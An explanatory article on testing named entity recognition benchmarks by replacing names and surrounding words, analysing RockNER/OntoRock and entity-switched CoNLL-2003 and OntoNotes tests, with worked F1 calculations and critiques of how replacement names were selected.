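# Testing NLP benchmarks by replacing names and context words

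## What a benchmark score measures and what a changed test adds

A benchmark in natural language processing (NLP), the computer processing of human language, is a fixed collection of texts with a correct answer attached to each. Researchers run a model on the texts and publish a score based on how often its output matches the answers. The score describes only those texts. Readers usually use it to predict how the model will do on other text of the same kind, but the prediction is weak if the test repeats names and phrasings from the model's training data. One way to check is to alter the test and score the model again. A program can replace each name with another of the same type (entity substitution) or keep the names and replace words around them (context substitution), and the correct answers are still known. Much of this work concerns named entity recognition (NER), the task of marking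 the names in a text and giving each a type.

### Scoring a labelled sentence

The standard example, "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad," comes from Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder's *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*. *U.N.* is an organisation, *Ekeus* a person and *Baghdad* a location. Each answer has a span, which is the exact words in the name, and a type. Under the usual rule, a prediction counts only if both are right, so a system that marks "official Ekeus" as a person gets no credit. Some researchers also report more lenient scores, such as the one in Srinivasan and Vajjala's *A Multilingual Evaluation of NER Robustness to Adversarial Inputs* (2023), which gives credit for a partly correct span.

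Precision is the share of the system's marked names that are correct. Recall is the share of the names in the text that the system finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a system marks *U.N.* as an organisation, marks *Ekeus* as a location and misses *Baghdad*. One of its two marks is correct, so precision is 1/2. It has correctly labelled one of the three names, so recall is 1/3. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.4. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower value, so a system can't score well by marking only the few names it is sure of. Papers report F1 either as a fraction or on a scale of 100.

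### Three datasets and the names they repeat

CoNLL-2003 is the oldest of the three NER datasets that recur in this literature. Its English part consists of Reuters news stories, with 14,987 training sentences from August 1996 and 3,684 test sentences from December 1996. The dataset has four entity types: person, organisation, location, and a miscellaneous class for items such as *Italian* or *1000 Lakes Rally*. OntoNotes 5.0 is larger and more varied, with 2.9 million words of English, Chinese and Arabic from newswire, broadcasts, telephone calls, web pages and the Bible, according to *OntoNotes Release 5.0* (Weischedel, Palmer and colleagues, 2013). Its annotators used 18 name types, according to *Towards Robust Linguistic Analysis Using OntoNotes* (Pradhan, Moschitti and colleagues, 2013).

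WNUT-17 is deliberately harder. Derczynski, Nichols and colleagues describe it in *Results of the WNUT2017 Shared Task on Novel and Emerging Entity Recognition*. They used 1,000 tweets as training data and collected test comments from Reddit, Twitter and StackExchange, excluding any that contained a name from the training data. The best of the seven competing systems reached an F1 of 41.86.

In *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition*, Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari (2020) counted how often test names in the other two datasets repeat names from the training data. They called a test name an exact match if the training data contained it in the same form and with the same type, a partial match if at least one of its content words occurred in a training name of that type, and new otherwise.

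| Dataset | Name types | Exact match | Partial match | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 4 | 52% | 20% | 28% |
| OntoNotes 5.0 | 18 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| WNUT-17 | 6 | none | 12% | 88% |

In CoNLL-2003, 82% of location mentions in the test set exactly match a mention in the training set, compared with only 14% of person mentions.

Repetition on this scale lets a system score without using the rest of the sentence. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder included a baseline program that labelled only names with a single type in the training data. It reached an F1 of 59.61 on the English test, about two thirds of the best competing system's 88.76. Derczynski and colleagues point out that if half the location names in a corpus are *London*, always recognising *London* takes a system much of the way to a high score. They therefore also computed an F1 over distinct names, in which *London* counts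 once.

Trained models do better than a lookup table, but they too do best on names that appeared in their training data. Taillé and colleagues tested a system built on word representations from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. On CoNLL-2003, its F1 was 95.7 for exact matches, 88.8 for partial matches and 82.2 for new names. F1 values do not average exactly, but weighting these by the shares in the table gives about 90.5, which is also the reported overall score. By the same calculation, the same model would score about 85, more than five points lower, on a test with 10% exact matches, 20% partial matches and 70% new names.

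Earlier systems had a wider gap between seen and unseen names. Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva (2017), in *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition*, ran three of them on corpora from several genres and found an average F1 of 76.74 on names seen in training and 53.76 on unseen ones, with most of the loss in recall. A simple memorisation score also predicted fairly well which corpora would be easy for the systems. In *Padārtha* (2026), a benchmark for classical Sanskrit, every tested model still recalled seen names far better than unseen ones. The gap was widest for models trained on the benchmark's own data. Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, had substantially higher recall on unseen names, between 55.6% and 67.2%.

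None of this isolates the effect of the name, however, because seen and unseen names appear in different sentences and also differ in frequency and ambiguity. Augenstein and colleagues found that most seen names in one corpus of Usenet posts had a different type in training, so having seen them helped little. When they trained on one news corpus and tested on others, scores were sometimes higher for unseen names, which they suspected was partly due to the regular wording of cricket reports. "Unseen" can also mean different things. *TMR* (2021) separates names made of new words from familiar words with a new type, such as *Newcastle* when it is a city in training and a football club in the test. A changed test avoids much of this trouble because it compares results on the same sentence before and after a change.

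### Filling a blank

Entity substitution needs only a list of names, but context substitution needs words that fit a particular place in a sentence. Researchers usually find these words with a masked language model, which is trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. BERT is the best-known example. Its training procedure selects 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) for prediction and hides most of them. *BERT* (2018) gives the example "my dog is hairy", in which the last word is hidden and the model has to predict it.

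The output for each blank is one score for every entry in the model's vocabulary, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) sets out. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries. Converted to probabilities and sorted, the scores form a ranked list of candidates. For "The man worked as a ___", the model page Hugging Face's *BERT base model (cased)* gives these five at the top:

1. lawyer (4.8%)
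2. waiter (3.7%)
3. cop (3.6%)
4. detective (3.1%)
5. doctor (2.7%)

Together they account for only about 18% of the probability. The rest is spread over the remaining vocabulary, which includes many other words that a reader would accept. A test builder can take the top candidate, draw one at random, or choose a less expected word from further down the list. The ranking reflects what was common in the training text, including its prejudices. When *woman* replaces *man*, *nurse* ranks first at 16.9%. The ranking measures how well a word fits the blank, not whether the new sentence still has the same correct answer.

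### Distribution shift and label preservation

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and its test data. Changes over time in the names that appear in the news can cause one. Augenstein and colleagues call this entity drift and give the example of *Yeltsin* in news of the 1990s and *Putin* in later news. Pradhan and colleagues attribute much of the drop in models' performance between sources to such changes in the people, places and events mentioned. The BERT-based system of Taillé and colleagues, trained on CoNLL-2003, scored 90.5 on that dataset's test set, 85.0 on OntoNotes and 37.6 on WNUT-17, with entity types matched as far as possible. But topics, spelling and style also change between a Reuters story and a Reddit comment, so names alone may not explain the drop. Substitution deliberately creates a smaller shift, confined to one part of the sentence.

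A test made by replacing names or context words is usable only if the correct answer to each changed example is still known, a requirement called label preservation. If a two-word name replaces *Ekeus*, the program must extend the labelled span to two words. It is harder to make sure that the entity type is still correct. Srinivasan and Vajjala give the example "It was the second costly blunder by Syria in four minutes", in which a publicly available model labels *Syria* a location. When *Hyderabad* replaces *Syria*, the model changes the label to organisation, and when *minutes* is then changed to *hours*, it changes the label back to location. Srinivasan and Vajjala hold that all three versions should have the location label. This is open to dispute for the change of name, since the sentence evidently describes a match and a reader might take Hyderabad for a club, which is an organisation.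 The change from minutes to hours is better evidence of instability, because the length of time has no bearing on whether Hyderabad is a city or a club.

### Reading a drop in the score

Researchers report the drop in score on a changed test either in points (the absolute drop) or as a percentage of the original score (the relative drop). A model that falls from 90 to 72 loses 18 points, or 20% of its original score. A model that falls from 60 to 48 also loses 20%, but only 12 points. Both results could be reported as "20% worse", which readers can mistake for a loss of 20 points.

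When each item has several changed versions, there is also a choice between average-case and worst-case scores. An average-case score is the mean over randomly drawn changes. A worst-case score counts an item as correct only if the model answers every version correctly. *DynaMath* (2024), a benchmark of mathematics questions with images, reports both for 501 questions with ten variants each. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025), a study of multiple-choice tests with reordered answers, shows why both are useful. An average of 0.5 may come from a model that answers half the questions correctly in every version and the other half in none, or from a model with an even chance of answering any version correctly. The worst-case score is 0.5 for the first model and, given enough versions, close to zero for the second.

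Worst-case scores also depend on how many versions of each item the researcher tries. If a model answers each version correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it answers all versions correctly for about 60% of items when there are ten versions (0.95 to the tenth power) and about 90% when there are two. Worst-case scores are therefore not comparable between tests that use different numbers of versions, and a low score does not mean that the model usually fails.

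### What a new error shows

If another surname replaces *Ekeus* in the earlier sentence, the word *official* before the name and the verb *heads* after it still point to a person. If the model labelled *Ekeus* correctly but gets the new surname wrong, the error shows that its output depended on the name, because nothing else in the input changed. This assumes that the model gives the same output every time. If it samples its answers, the researcher must first find out how often the answer changes when the text does not. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021) rely on this reasoning in *RockNER*, a test built from Wikidata names and a masked language model, when they argue that a model able to use context should still label a name correctly after it is changed.

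The argument holds only where the text still determines the answer. In "U.N. official", an unfamiliar word in place of *U.N.* could be a country, a city or a company, and a human reader would also have to know the name. An error there reflects a gap in the model's knowledge rather than a failure to use the context. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the context either. BERT was pretrained on English Wikipedia, so a replacement absent from the benchmark's training set may still have appeared in its pretraining data.

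A changed test can support a general claim about a model, rather than just show a single error, only if every item is labeled correctly, the sentences are plausible, and nobody chose the replacements because they cause errors. Wrong labels are the most direct threat to such a claim. If 5% of the items are mislabeled, a flawless model scores about 95% and appears to have lost five points.

A changed sentence can be implausible even when its label is still correct. Srinivasan and Vajjala shuffled names of the same type around a test set, so that a spokesman who "told Reuters" something in the original now "told Watford". Both are organisations, so the label is still right, but hardly any newspaper would print the sentence. A mistake on it is therefore poor evidence about how the model handles real news.

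How a test's examples are selected affects the error rate it produces. If a model gets 100 names wrong in a list of 1,000 replacement names, a random draw from the list produces errors about 10% of the time, while a test made only from those 100 names can produce errors nearly every time. Both tests show that such names exist, but only the random draw estimates how common they are. A model-selected test is one whose examples were kept because some model failed on them. RockNER is partly model-selected, because Lin and colleagues kept only names that the tested models had got wrong when shown the name alone.

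## RockNER: a test built from Wikidata and a masked language model

Lin and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, designed RockNER to change both the names in an NER example and the words around them. They ran it on the development and test sets of OntoNotes 5.0 and called the result OntoRock. The best of the six models they tested fell from an F1 of 92.4 on the original test sentences to 58.5 on the changed ones. What we can conclude about benchmark scores from that drop depends on how the program picked the new names and words.

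In one published RockNER example, the original sentence is "Next is Yang Yang, a host of Beijing Traffic Radio Station." *Yang Yang* is a person and the radio station is an organisation. Entity substitution changes the sentence to "Next is A.A. Sidhu, a host of Beijing Tiyu Guangbo." (*Tiyu guangbo* is romanised Chinese for "sports broadcasting".) The best model, RoBERTa-CRF, labelled *A.A. Sidhu* correctly but also labelled *Beijing Tiyu Guangbo* as a person.

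### Finding a replacement for each name

RockNER takes its new names from Wikidata, a public database with a numbered item for each person, place, organisation or other thing it covers. To find a suitable replacement, RockNER must first identify the original name's item. It uses BLINK, a program that Wu, Petroni and colleagues (2019) describe in *Scalable Zero-shot Entity Linking with Dense Entity Retrieval*. BLINK matches a name in a text to a Wikipedia article, which leads to the Wikidata item.

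BLINK uses one BERT network to turn the name and its surrounding words into a vector, a list of numbers, and another to do the same for each article's title and first ten sentences. The dot product of the two vectors measures how well they match. A slower network then processes the sentence together with each of the best-matching article descriptions, at most 100, and ranks these candidates again. Choosing from all 5.9 million Wikipedia articles, BLINK linked 91.5% of names in a standard test collection to the right article, and 92.8% after extra training on that collection.

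Wu and colleagues assumed that every name has a Wikipedia article. Some names in OntoNotes may not have one, but BLINK would still link them to the closest match it can find. Even at the 8.5% error rate from Wu and colleagues' own test, BLINK would link about 460 of the 5,461 non-person names in the OntoNotes test set incorrectly. Lin and colleagues removed incorrect links by hand.

The program then looks up the item's class, which Wikidata records in a property called "instance of" (P31). *Beijing* is item Q956, and its class in the published diagram is "big city". Next, the program collects other members of the same class, such as Perm, Bari and Andria. Similarly, *New Year* belongs to the class "public holiday", which also includes Anzac Day, Palm Sunday and Casimir Pulaski Day. Lin and colleagues do not print the class of the radio station, but its replacement is another Beijing broadcaster.

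These classes are much narrower than the OntoNotes types. OntoNotes labels banks, ministries and football clubs all as organisations, so a program that matched only the type could replace a news agency with a football club. Srinivasan and Vajjala's shuffling did this when it replaced *Reuters* with *Watford*. Matching the class makes such replacements less likely.

Wikidata's classes need some care, however, because an item can belong to several, and a search for one class misses items filed under its subclasses. In an example from the tutorial page *Instances and Classes*, a search for films set in the *Star Wars* universe returns only ten and leaves out *The Phantom Menace*, which Wikidata lists as a "feature film" rather than a "film". In RockNER, a city filed only under some other class would never replace Beijing, and an item with two classes could bring in names of the wrong kind. Lin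 and colleagues therefore also curated the list of classes by hand. Their final list for the test set has 1,090 classes, with an average of about five original names and about 250 replacements each.

People's names need a different method because Wikidata's policy is to give every person the class "human" and record the occupation separately, so the class cannot distinguish a radio host from a film director. Lin and colleagues instead combined first, middle and last names at random, which they considered more efficient. They followed the method of EdJoPaTo's *Set of given and last names pulled from Wikidata*, a small software package. Its given names include *Akira* and *Marie*, and its family names include *Ling* and *Owen*, so a random combination can join names from different languages. The dictionary has 9,522 names of people and, with the other types included, 279,290 replacements for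 the 7,433 names in the test set.

To build the changed test, the program replaces names with random draws from the matching part of the dictionary. When *A.A. Sidhu* replaces *Yang Yang*, the labelled span stays two words long. When *Beijing Tiyu Guangbo* replaces *Beijing Traffic Radio Station*, the program must shorten the span from four words to three and keep the type "organisation". Some names don't change. In another published example, *Jim Henson Company Lot* replaces *China World Trade Center*, but *Guomao Bridge* stays in the same sentence.

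### Rewording the rest of the sentence

Context substitution hides up to three randomly chosen nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs outside the names. BERT then fills the blanks from left to right, so each new word can influence the next. Lin and colleagues give the example "I thank my Beijing friends and wish everyone a Happy New Year." After both kinds of substitution, it becomes "I admire my Bari roommates and wish everyone a Happy Casimir Pulaski Day." Context substitution changed *thank* to *admire* and *friends* to *roommates*.

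The program fills each blank with a word that BERT ranks between 100 and 200. Lin and colleagues chose this range instead of BERT's best guesses to make the context harder while keeping the sentence grammatical. A word at rank 100 has a probability of at most 1%, since the 99 words above it are at least as likely and all the probabilities add up to one. With about a hundred choices for each blank, a sentence with three blanks has about a million possible combinations.

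How odd the result sounds depends on the blank. Many occupations would fit after "The man worked as a", so the 150th candidate may still be sensible. Where only a few words fit, the 150th is probably a poor choice. The new word can also change what the sentence implies about a name. Suppose the program hides *host* in the Yang Yang sentence. If BERT supplied *founder*, the name after "a founder of" would still read as an organisation. If it supplied *native*, the name after "a native of" would read as a place, but the program would still copy the label "organisation". Lin and colleagues describe no rule to exclude such words and report no human check of the finished labels.

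In *Attack Named Entity Recognition by Entity Boundary Interference*, Yang, Wu and Zhao (2023) object to word substitution in NER because changing a single word can create a new name or alter the type of an existing one, which they call label shift. In their example, another program changed *Sydney*, correctly labeled as a place, to *soccer* in a phrase about the 2000 Sydney Paralympics. RockNER's entity substitution avoids that mistake by replacing cities with cities, but its context substitution is less protected because the published procedure doesn't prevent BERT from filling a blank with a name.

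### How Lin and colleagues selected the names

Lin and colleagues tested each candidate name from a Wikidata class by giving it to the NER systems as a sentence of its own. They added only the names that the systems labelled incorrectly to the dictionary, and later scored these same systems. For example, *Bari* could replace *Beijing* only if the systems mislabelled *Bari* on its own.

The filter is suitable for testing whether a model can use context. If a model recognises a name by itself, labelling it correctly in a sentence shows little about whether the model used the other words. But the filter also removes the names on which the model would have done best. New names in real text would include both names the model recognises by themselves and names it doesn't, and its score would depend on the proportion of each.

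A short formula shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the share of candidate names that a model labels correctly in isolation. Let *a* be its recall on those names in full sentences, and *b* its recall on the rest. On names drawn at random from all the candidates, its recall would be

recall = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

OntoRock measures something close to *b* alone. RoBERTa-CRF's recall falls from 91.8% on the original test to 63.7% when only the names change. Lin and colleagues do not report *p* or *a*, so we cannot calculate the recall on random names from their results. The table below assumes *a* is 90%, slightly below the model's recall on the original names.

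| Candidates labelled correctly in isolation (assumed) | Estimated recall on a random draw | Fall from the original 91.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 23 points |
| 50% | 77% | 15 points |
| 80% | 85% | 7 points |

So the measured fall of 28 points is compatible with a fall of 7 or 23 points on unselected names. It would take a test with randomly drawn names to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

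Lin and colleagues also leave two details of the filter unclear. They write that they kept names "the target models predict incorrectly", which could mean that all six models had to fail or that one failure was enough. If one was enough, some names in the dictionary are easy for the other five. They also describe the filter for names collected from Wikidata classes, but do not state whether they applied it to the randomly assembled names of people.

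### How they selected the new wording

Lin and colleagues selected the context changes separately. Their program made several rewordings of each sentence and ran them through BLSTM-CRF, the weakest of the six models. They then kept rewordings that lowered its performance. As with a worst-case score, the result depends on how many rewordings they tried, which they do not report.

The context changes still lowered BLSTM-CRF's F1 by only 7.3 points, from 84.6 to 77.3. The selection favoured rewordings that hurt this model, so rewordings chosen at random from the same candidates would very probably have lowered its score less. The result is therefore stronger evidence that BLSTM-CRF can handle changes of this size than the same drop on a random test would be.

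The other five models lost between 4.6 and 5.5 points. BLSTM-CRF may have lost more partly because the test was selected to be hard for it. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) warns that, in other language tasks, filtering a test with one model can make the test seem harder than it is when that model takes it. But BLSTM-CRF also had the lowest score on the original sentences, and a weaker model might have lost more even without this selection.

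### What OntoRock contains

The OntoRock test set has 8,262 sentences and about 153,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks). RockNER replaced 6,939 of its 7,433 names (93%) and 15,664 context words (just under two per sentence). The changes affect 97.5% of the sentences. The development set is about the same size, and the training set is unchanged.

OntoRock covers the 11 OntoNotes types that refer to things such as people, places, organisations and laws. It leaves out the other seven, which are for values such as dates and percentages.

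Lin and colleagues measured how unfamiliar the new names are by calculating the share of distinct words in the test names that also occur in names in the training set. Replacing the names lowered this share from 68.13% to 31.44%. The table gives the share for the five types whose names contain the most distinct words, and for products, which had the second-least familiar names, after languages.

| Entity type | Original test | OntoRock |
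|---|---|---|
| Countries, cities and states | 75.9% | 17.3% |
| People | 61.6% | 32.0% |
| Organisations | 67.4% | 26.2% |
| Nationalities, religious and political groups | 78.1% | 8.2% |
| Works of art | 37.1% | 18.0% |
| Products | 44.4% | 7.6% |
| All eleven types | 68.1% | 31.4% |

The overall share for OntoRock is higher than the share for almost every single type because a word can occur in training names of one type and test names of another. The published counts imply that at least 300 distinct words in the OntoRock names occur in the training names only under a different type. What the model learned about these words in training therefore points to the wrong type. *Company* in *Jim Henson Company Lot* may be one of them. The correct type there is "facility", used for buildings and similar structures, but RoBERTa-CRF marked *Jim Henson Company* as an organisation.

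The new names are also longer. Lin and colleagues' published data files have one token per line, and the test file with only the names changed has 4,917 more lines than the original, or about 0.7 extra tokens per replaced name. A model has more chances to get the boundaries of a longer name wrong, so part of the drop may come from length rather than unfamiliarity.

Outside researchers can check the development set for mistakes, but the public test files do not include the answers. To get a test score, researchers have to submit predictions through the project website. Its leaderboard lists only the six models that Lin and colleagues tested themselves.

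### Results for the six models

BLSTM-CRF is a recurrent neural network trained only on the OntoNotes training set. SpaCy and Stanza are ready-made language-processing toolkits that, according to Lin and colleagues, were trained on more NER data. The other three, BERT-CRF, Flair and RoBERTa-CRF, use language models already trained on large amounts of unlabelled text. RoBERTa is a later variant of BERT. "CRF" stands for conditional random field, a final layer that chooses the labels of a sentence as a sequence rather than one word at a time. All of these systems predate recent large language models.

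The table gives each model's F1 on the original test and the three versions of OntoRock. The last column gives the relative drop when both names and context change.

| Model | Original | Names changed | Context changed | Both changed | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSTM-CRF | 84.6 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 32.4 | 62% |
| spaCy | 87.3 | 43.9 | 81.8 | 40.1 | 54% |
| Stanza | 87.9 | 56.1 | 83.0 | 51.7 | 41% |
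| BERT-CRF | 90.6 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 54.6 | 40% |
| Flair | 90.7 | 59.6 | 86.1 | 55.3 | 39% |
| RoBERTa-CRF | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 | 37% |

Changing the names lowers every model's score far more than changing the context does. RoBERTa-CRF loses 29.0 points when the names change and 5.2 when the context changes. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models memorise names instead of reasoning from the context, but the comparison is uneven because the program replaced nearly every name and only about a tenth of the tokens around them. It also chose names because they were hard for the tested models, and rewordings because they were hard for BLSTM-CRF.

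For all six models, the losses from the two kinds of change add up to within two points of the loss on the fully changed test. RoBERTa-CRF, for example, loses 29.0 and 5.2 points from the separate changes, a total of 34.2, and 33.9 points on the fully changed test. This suggests that the two kinds of change mostly cause errors on different names. Lin and colleagues draw the same conclusion from comparing the names a model got wrong in each version. They report a Jaccard similarity of 0.04, meaning that only 4% of the names missed in either version were missed in both.

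That figure is surprisingly low. RoBERTa-CRF misses 36.3% of names after entity substitution and 13.0% after context substitution. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, chance overlap alone would give a similarity of about 0.11. One would expect even more overlap, because some sentences are simply hard. The figure may be low because new names of a different length shift the words after them, which makes it difficult to match a name across versions. Lin and colleagues do not explain how they matched names.

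Yang and colleagues later ran their own adaptation of RockNER against RoBERTa-large. They counted an attack as successful if it changed any of the labels that the model assigned to a sentence. The attack succeeded on 17.1% of examples from the English part of OntoNotes, compared with 72.2% for the Chinese part and 64.3% for WNUT-17. The English figure counts sentences rather than names, which may partly explain why it seems low beside a 29-point fall in F1. Only 4,561 of the 9,479 sentences in their English test set contain a name. If the 17.1% refers to all 9,479 sentences, and the changes affected only sentences with names, the rate for those sentences would be about 36%. Yang and colleagues also do not report whether they repeated the selection of names against their own model, so their result neither confirms nor contradicts the original one.

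### What kinds of errors the new names cause

When the names change, RoBERTa-CRF's precision falls from 92.9% to 63.1%, and its recall falls about as much, from 91.8% to 63.7%. Augenstein and colleagues had found that older systems lost mainly recall on unseen names. Equal losses would be expected if a model detects a name but gives it the wrong type or boundaries, because each such mistake counts as both an incorrect mark and a missed name.

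Lin and colleagues sorted the model's answers by whether the type was right and how many words of the span were wrong. The results seem to compare replaced and unreplaced names within the changed test, OntoRock, although they are presented as a comparison between OntoRock and the original test, OntoNotes. The reported share of fully correct names in OntoNotes is 86.44%, which does not match the model's recall of 91.8% on the original test. The detailed table labels that column "Unattacked", and each of its percentages for this model corresponds to a whole number of names out of 494, which is exactly how many names RockNER left unreplaced.

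| RoBERTa-CRF's answer | Unreplaced names | Replaced names |
|---|---|---|
| Type and span correct | 86.4% | 62.6% |
| Type correct, span wrong | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| Type wrong, span correct | 4.5% | 14.3% |
| Type and span wrong | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| Name not marked | 7.1% | 10.8% |

The model's answer is fully correct 23.9 percentage points less often for the replaced names. Wrong types make up a little over half of that difference, wrong spans with the right type about a third, and names the model did not mark the rest. Because the two columns contain different names, part of the difference could come from the kinds of names that RockNER could not replace. Even without the comparison, the right-hand column describes the model's errors on new names.

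The published examples include each of these errors. For *Beijing Tiyu Guangbo*, the model found the right span but assigned the wrong type. The original name contained the words *Radio Station*, which identify it as an organisation even without context, but the new name has no such clue for a reader of English. Lin and colleagues argue that "a host of" should have been enough to identify the type, and the phrase does make a second person's name unlikely.

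In a sentence about traffic, the model did not mark *R15 road* at all, although it correctly marked *A821 autoroute* a few words later. When *Danish Realm* replaced *China*, it marked only *Danish* and labeled it a nationality. When *Restoration Day of the Independent Czech State* replaced *New Year*, it stopped one word too early and again labeled the span a nationality, even though the next word was *holiday*.

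The mistake on the sentence with *Jim Henson Company Lot* is easier to excuse than the one on the holiday sentence. The first sentence places the speaker on the twelfth floor of a lot, and a human reader might well decide that the speaker worked for the company. The holiday sentence has no comparable problem, since the replacement contains the word *Day* and comes directly before *holiday*.

Confusion between two types of location increased the most, by 30 points. OntoNotes has one type for countries, cities and states and another for other locations, such as mountains and lakes, but many other schemes, including CoNLL-2003's, have a single location type. Only 179 of the 7,433 test names belong to the second type, so this confusion affects the overall score less than its size suggests.

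### Replacing only some of the names

Lin and colleagues also made versions of the test with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the names replaced. Scores fell as more names were replaced, and fell faster for weaker models. They published these results only as a graph, but the intermediate values can be estimated. If replacing one name does not affect how the model labels the others, its recall is a weighted average of its recall on the original test and on the fully replaced one. For RoBERTa-CRF with 20% of names replaced, that is 0.8 × 91.8 + 0.2 × 63.7, or about 86%.

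The headline OntoRock score of 58.5 is for text in which nearly every name is new and selected for difficulty, and the context has also been changed. A company that labels news about a fairly stable set of politicians and firms would encounter far fewer such names, so the score may not apply to its work.

### The ranking of the models

The six models rank in the same order on the original test and the fully changed one: RoBERTa-CRF, Flair, BERT-CRF, Stanza, spaCy and BLSTM-CRF, from best to worst. The order is also the same when only the names or only the context changes. Someone choosing the best of these six would therefore pick the same model with the original benchmark or OntoRock. The order of Flair and BERT-CRF means little, because they are only 0.1 points apart on the original test, and BERT-CRF is ahead on the development set both before and after the changes.

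The gaps between the models' scores change much more than their ranking. On the original test, Stanza leads spaCy by 0.6 points, a difference many users would ignore when choosing a toolkit. Its lead grows to 11.6 points when both names and context are changed. The gap between the best and worst of the six models grows from 7.8 to 26.1 points.

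## Replacing names without choosing the ones that cause failures

OntoRock's names come from a list of known mistakes, so its scores don't measure how far performance would fall with untested names. Several groups have run experiments that help measure this, drawing names at random from public lists before running the models. In some of these experiments BERT scored higher on the changed text than on the original, and in others it lost more than 20 points. The result depended mostly on the source of the new names, the type of name replaced and the task.

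### People's names from fifteen countries

In *Entity-Switched Datasets*, Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020) replaced the names of people in the English test set of CoNLL-2003. For each of the 15 most populous countries, they collected 20 common first names and 10 common family names from Wikipedia, baby-name websites and similar lists, and paired each first name with a random family name. China has two lists, one for the mainland and one for Taiwan. The United States also has two. One contains common names such as *John Smith*, and the other, which they call difficult, contains Native American names, African American names, and names that are also places or ordinary words, such as *Madison* and *Brown*.

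They put a single name into every person slot of the test set, scored the models, and then repeated this with the next name. Where the original text had only a first name or only a surname, they used the matching part of the new name. The result for a list is the average over its 20 versions. The rest of each sentence stays the same, so a difference in scores between two countries comes from the names.

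The table gives BERT's results on people for some of the 17 lists.

| Source of names | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.2 |
| United States, common | 98.4 | 99.7 | 99.1 |
| Russia | 98.4 | 99.3 | 98.9 |
| India | 98.4 | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| Ethiopia | 98.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| Nigeria | 98.2 | 90.2 | 93.8 |
| United States, difficult | 98.1 | 88.5 | 92.3 |
| Indonesia | 97.8 | 85.8 | 92.0 |
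| Vietnam | 98.0 | 84.2 | 89.8 |

BERT did better on five of the lists than on the original names. Its unweighted mean score across all 17 lists is about 96.2, two points below its score on the original names. Precision hardly changes, so BERT's extra errors are mostly words in people's names that it failed to mark as part of a name.

The gains make sense because few of the people named in the test set also appear in the training set, so replacing a name rarely removes one the model has learned. *Chris Collins* may be easier to recognize than the names of many athletes and officials in Reuters stories from 1996. For text full of common American names, the original benchmark score slightly understates BERT's performance.

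Agarwal and colleagues also tested two older recurrent networks, one that used only whole words and one that also used their letters. BERT had the highest F1 of the three models on the original test but the lowest on Ethiopian, Nigerian and Filipino names. On Ethiopian names, BERT scored 94.1, compared with 96.6 for the word-based network and 97.9 for the one that also used letters.

Twenty names are a small sample, so one name can noticeably shift a country's average. The word-based network scored only 37.9 on *My On*, a Vietnamese name that looks like two English words. Without it, the network's Vietnamese average would be 86.6 instead of 84.2. *Trinity Washington*, on the difficult American list, scored 37.8. Leaving it out would raise that list's average from 90.2 to 93.0, still below the 96.7 on the original test. The finding that Vietnamese names lower scores is still fairly secure,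 because BERT shows a similar loss on a different dataset. On people in the newswire part of OntoNotes, its F1 was 96.9 with the original names, 96.6 with Indian names and 90.5 with Vietnamese names.

All these scores count words instead of whole names. Suppose a model finds both words of 90 two-word names and only one word of another ten. Its recall is 95% by this measure and 90% under the usual rule, which gives no credit for half a name. Losses can therefore look smaller here than in studies that use the usual rule.

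### Replacing places and organisations

Scores fell further when other types of name changed too. Agarwal and colleagues made two versions of the CoNLL-2003 test set by replacing the names of people, locations and organisations with randomly drawn Indian or Vietnamese names. They sorted the organisations by hand into ten groups, such as banks, newspapers and sports teams, so that a newspaper's name would not replace a bank's. They did not change names in the miscellaneous class or the names of international bodies such as the United Nations.

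BERT's F1 across all entity types fell from 94.4 to 91.5 with Indian names and 88.2 with Vietnamese names. The word-based network fell from 91.2 to 80.7 with Indian names and 73.6 with Vietnamese names. Since Indian names for people had not hurt BERT, its loss on the Indian version probably comes from the places and organisations. This explanation fits the fact that the dataset repeats places far more often than people.

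Some of the loss may also come from replacements that made sentences odd. The lists of replacement locations contained villages, cities and provinces but no countries, so "Japan began the defence of their Asian Cup title" became a sentence about Dhanbad, an Indian city, playing in a competition for national teams.

Vajjala and Balasubramaniam (2022), in *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?*, found a similar contrast between people and places in OntoNotes, the dataset behind OntoRock. They replaced one type of name at a time using Faker, a Python package that generates invented personal data for a chosen country. In another version, they replaced every person's name with the word *Dodo*. They ran three ready-made toolkits and scored whole names. The table gives the F1 on the type of name that changed.

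| Names in the test set | Stanza | spaCy | Spark NLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, original | 93.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| *Dodo* | 93.0 | 91.5 | 83.0 |
| American | 88.2 | 92.1 | 90.5 |
| Indian | 90.4 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| Indian, women only | 90.2 | 91.4 | 90.3 |
| Thai, women only | 80.8 | 83.6 | 80.6 |
| Countries, cities and states, original | 95.2 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| Irish | 68.4 | 73.5 | 68.8 |

Changing people's names lowered a toolkit's overall F1 by at most 3.4 points, while substituting Irish place names lowered it by 6.6 to 8.0 points. Vajjala and Balasubramaniam suggest that the toolkits had memorised more of the places, because 75.7% of the words in the original place names also occur in the training data, compared with 61.2% for people's names.

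The Irish test is also less natural than the tests on people. Its program could replace both *Russia* and *Beijing* only with Irish names. If the original name had several words, the program replaced every word after the first with a place-name suffix, which could produce the name of a place that doesn't exist. A drop as large as 22 to 27 points shouldn't be attributed to memorisation alone, because some of the new names may not look like names of countries or cities.

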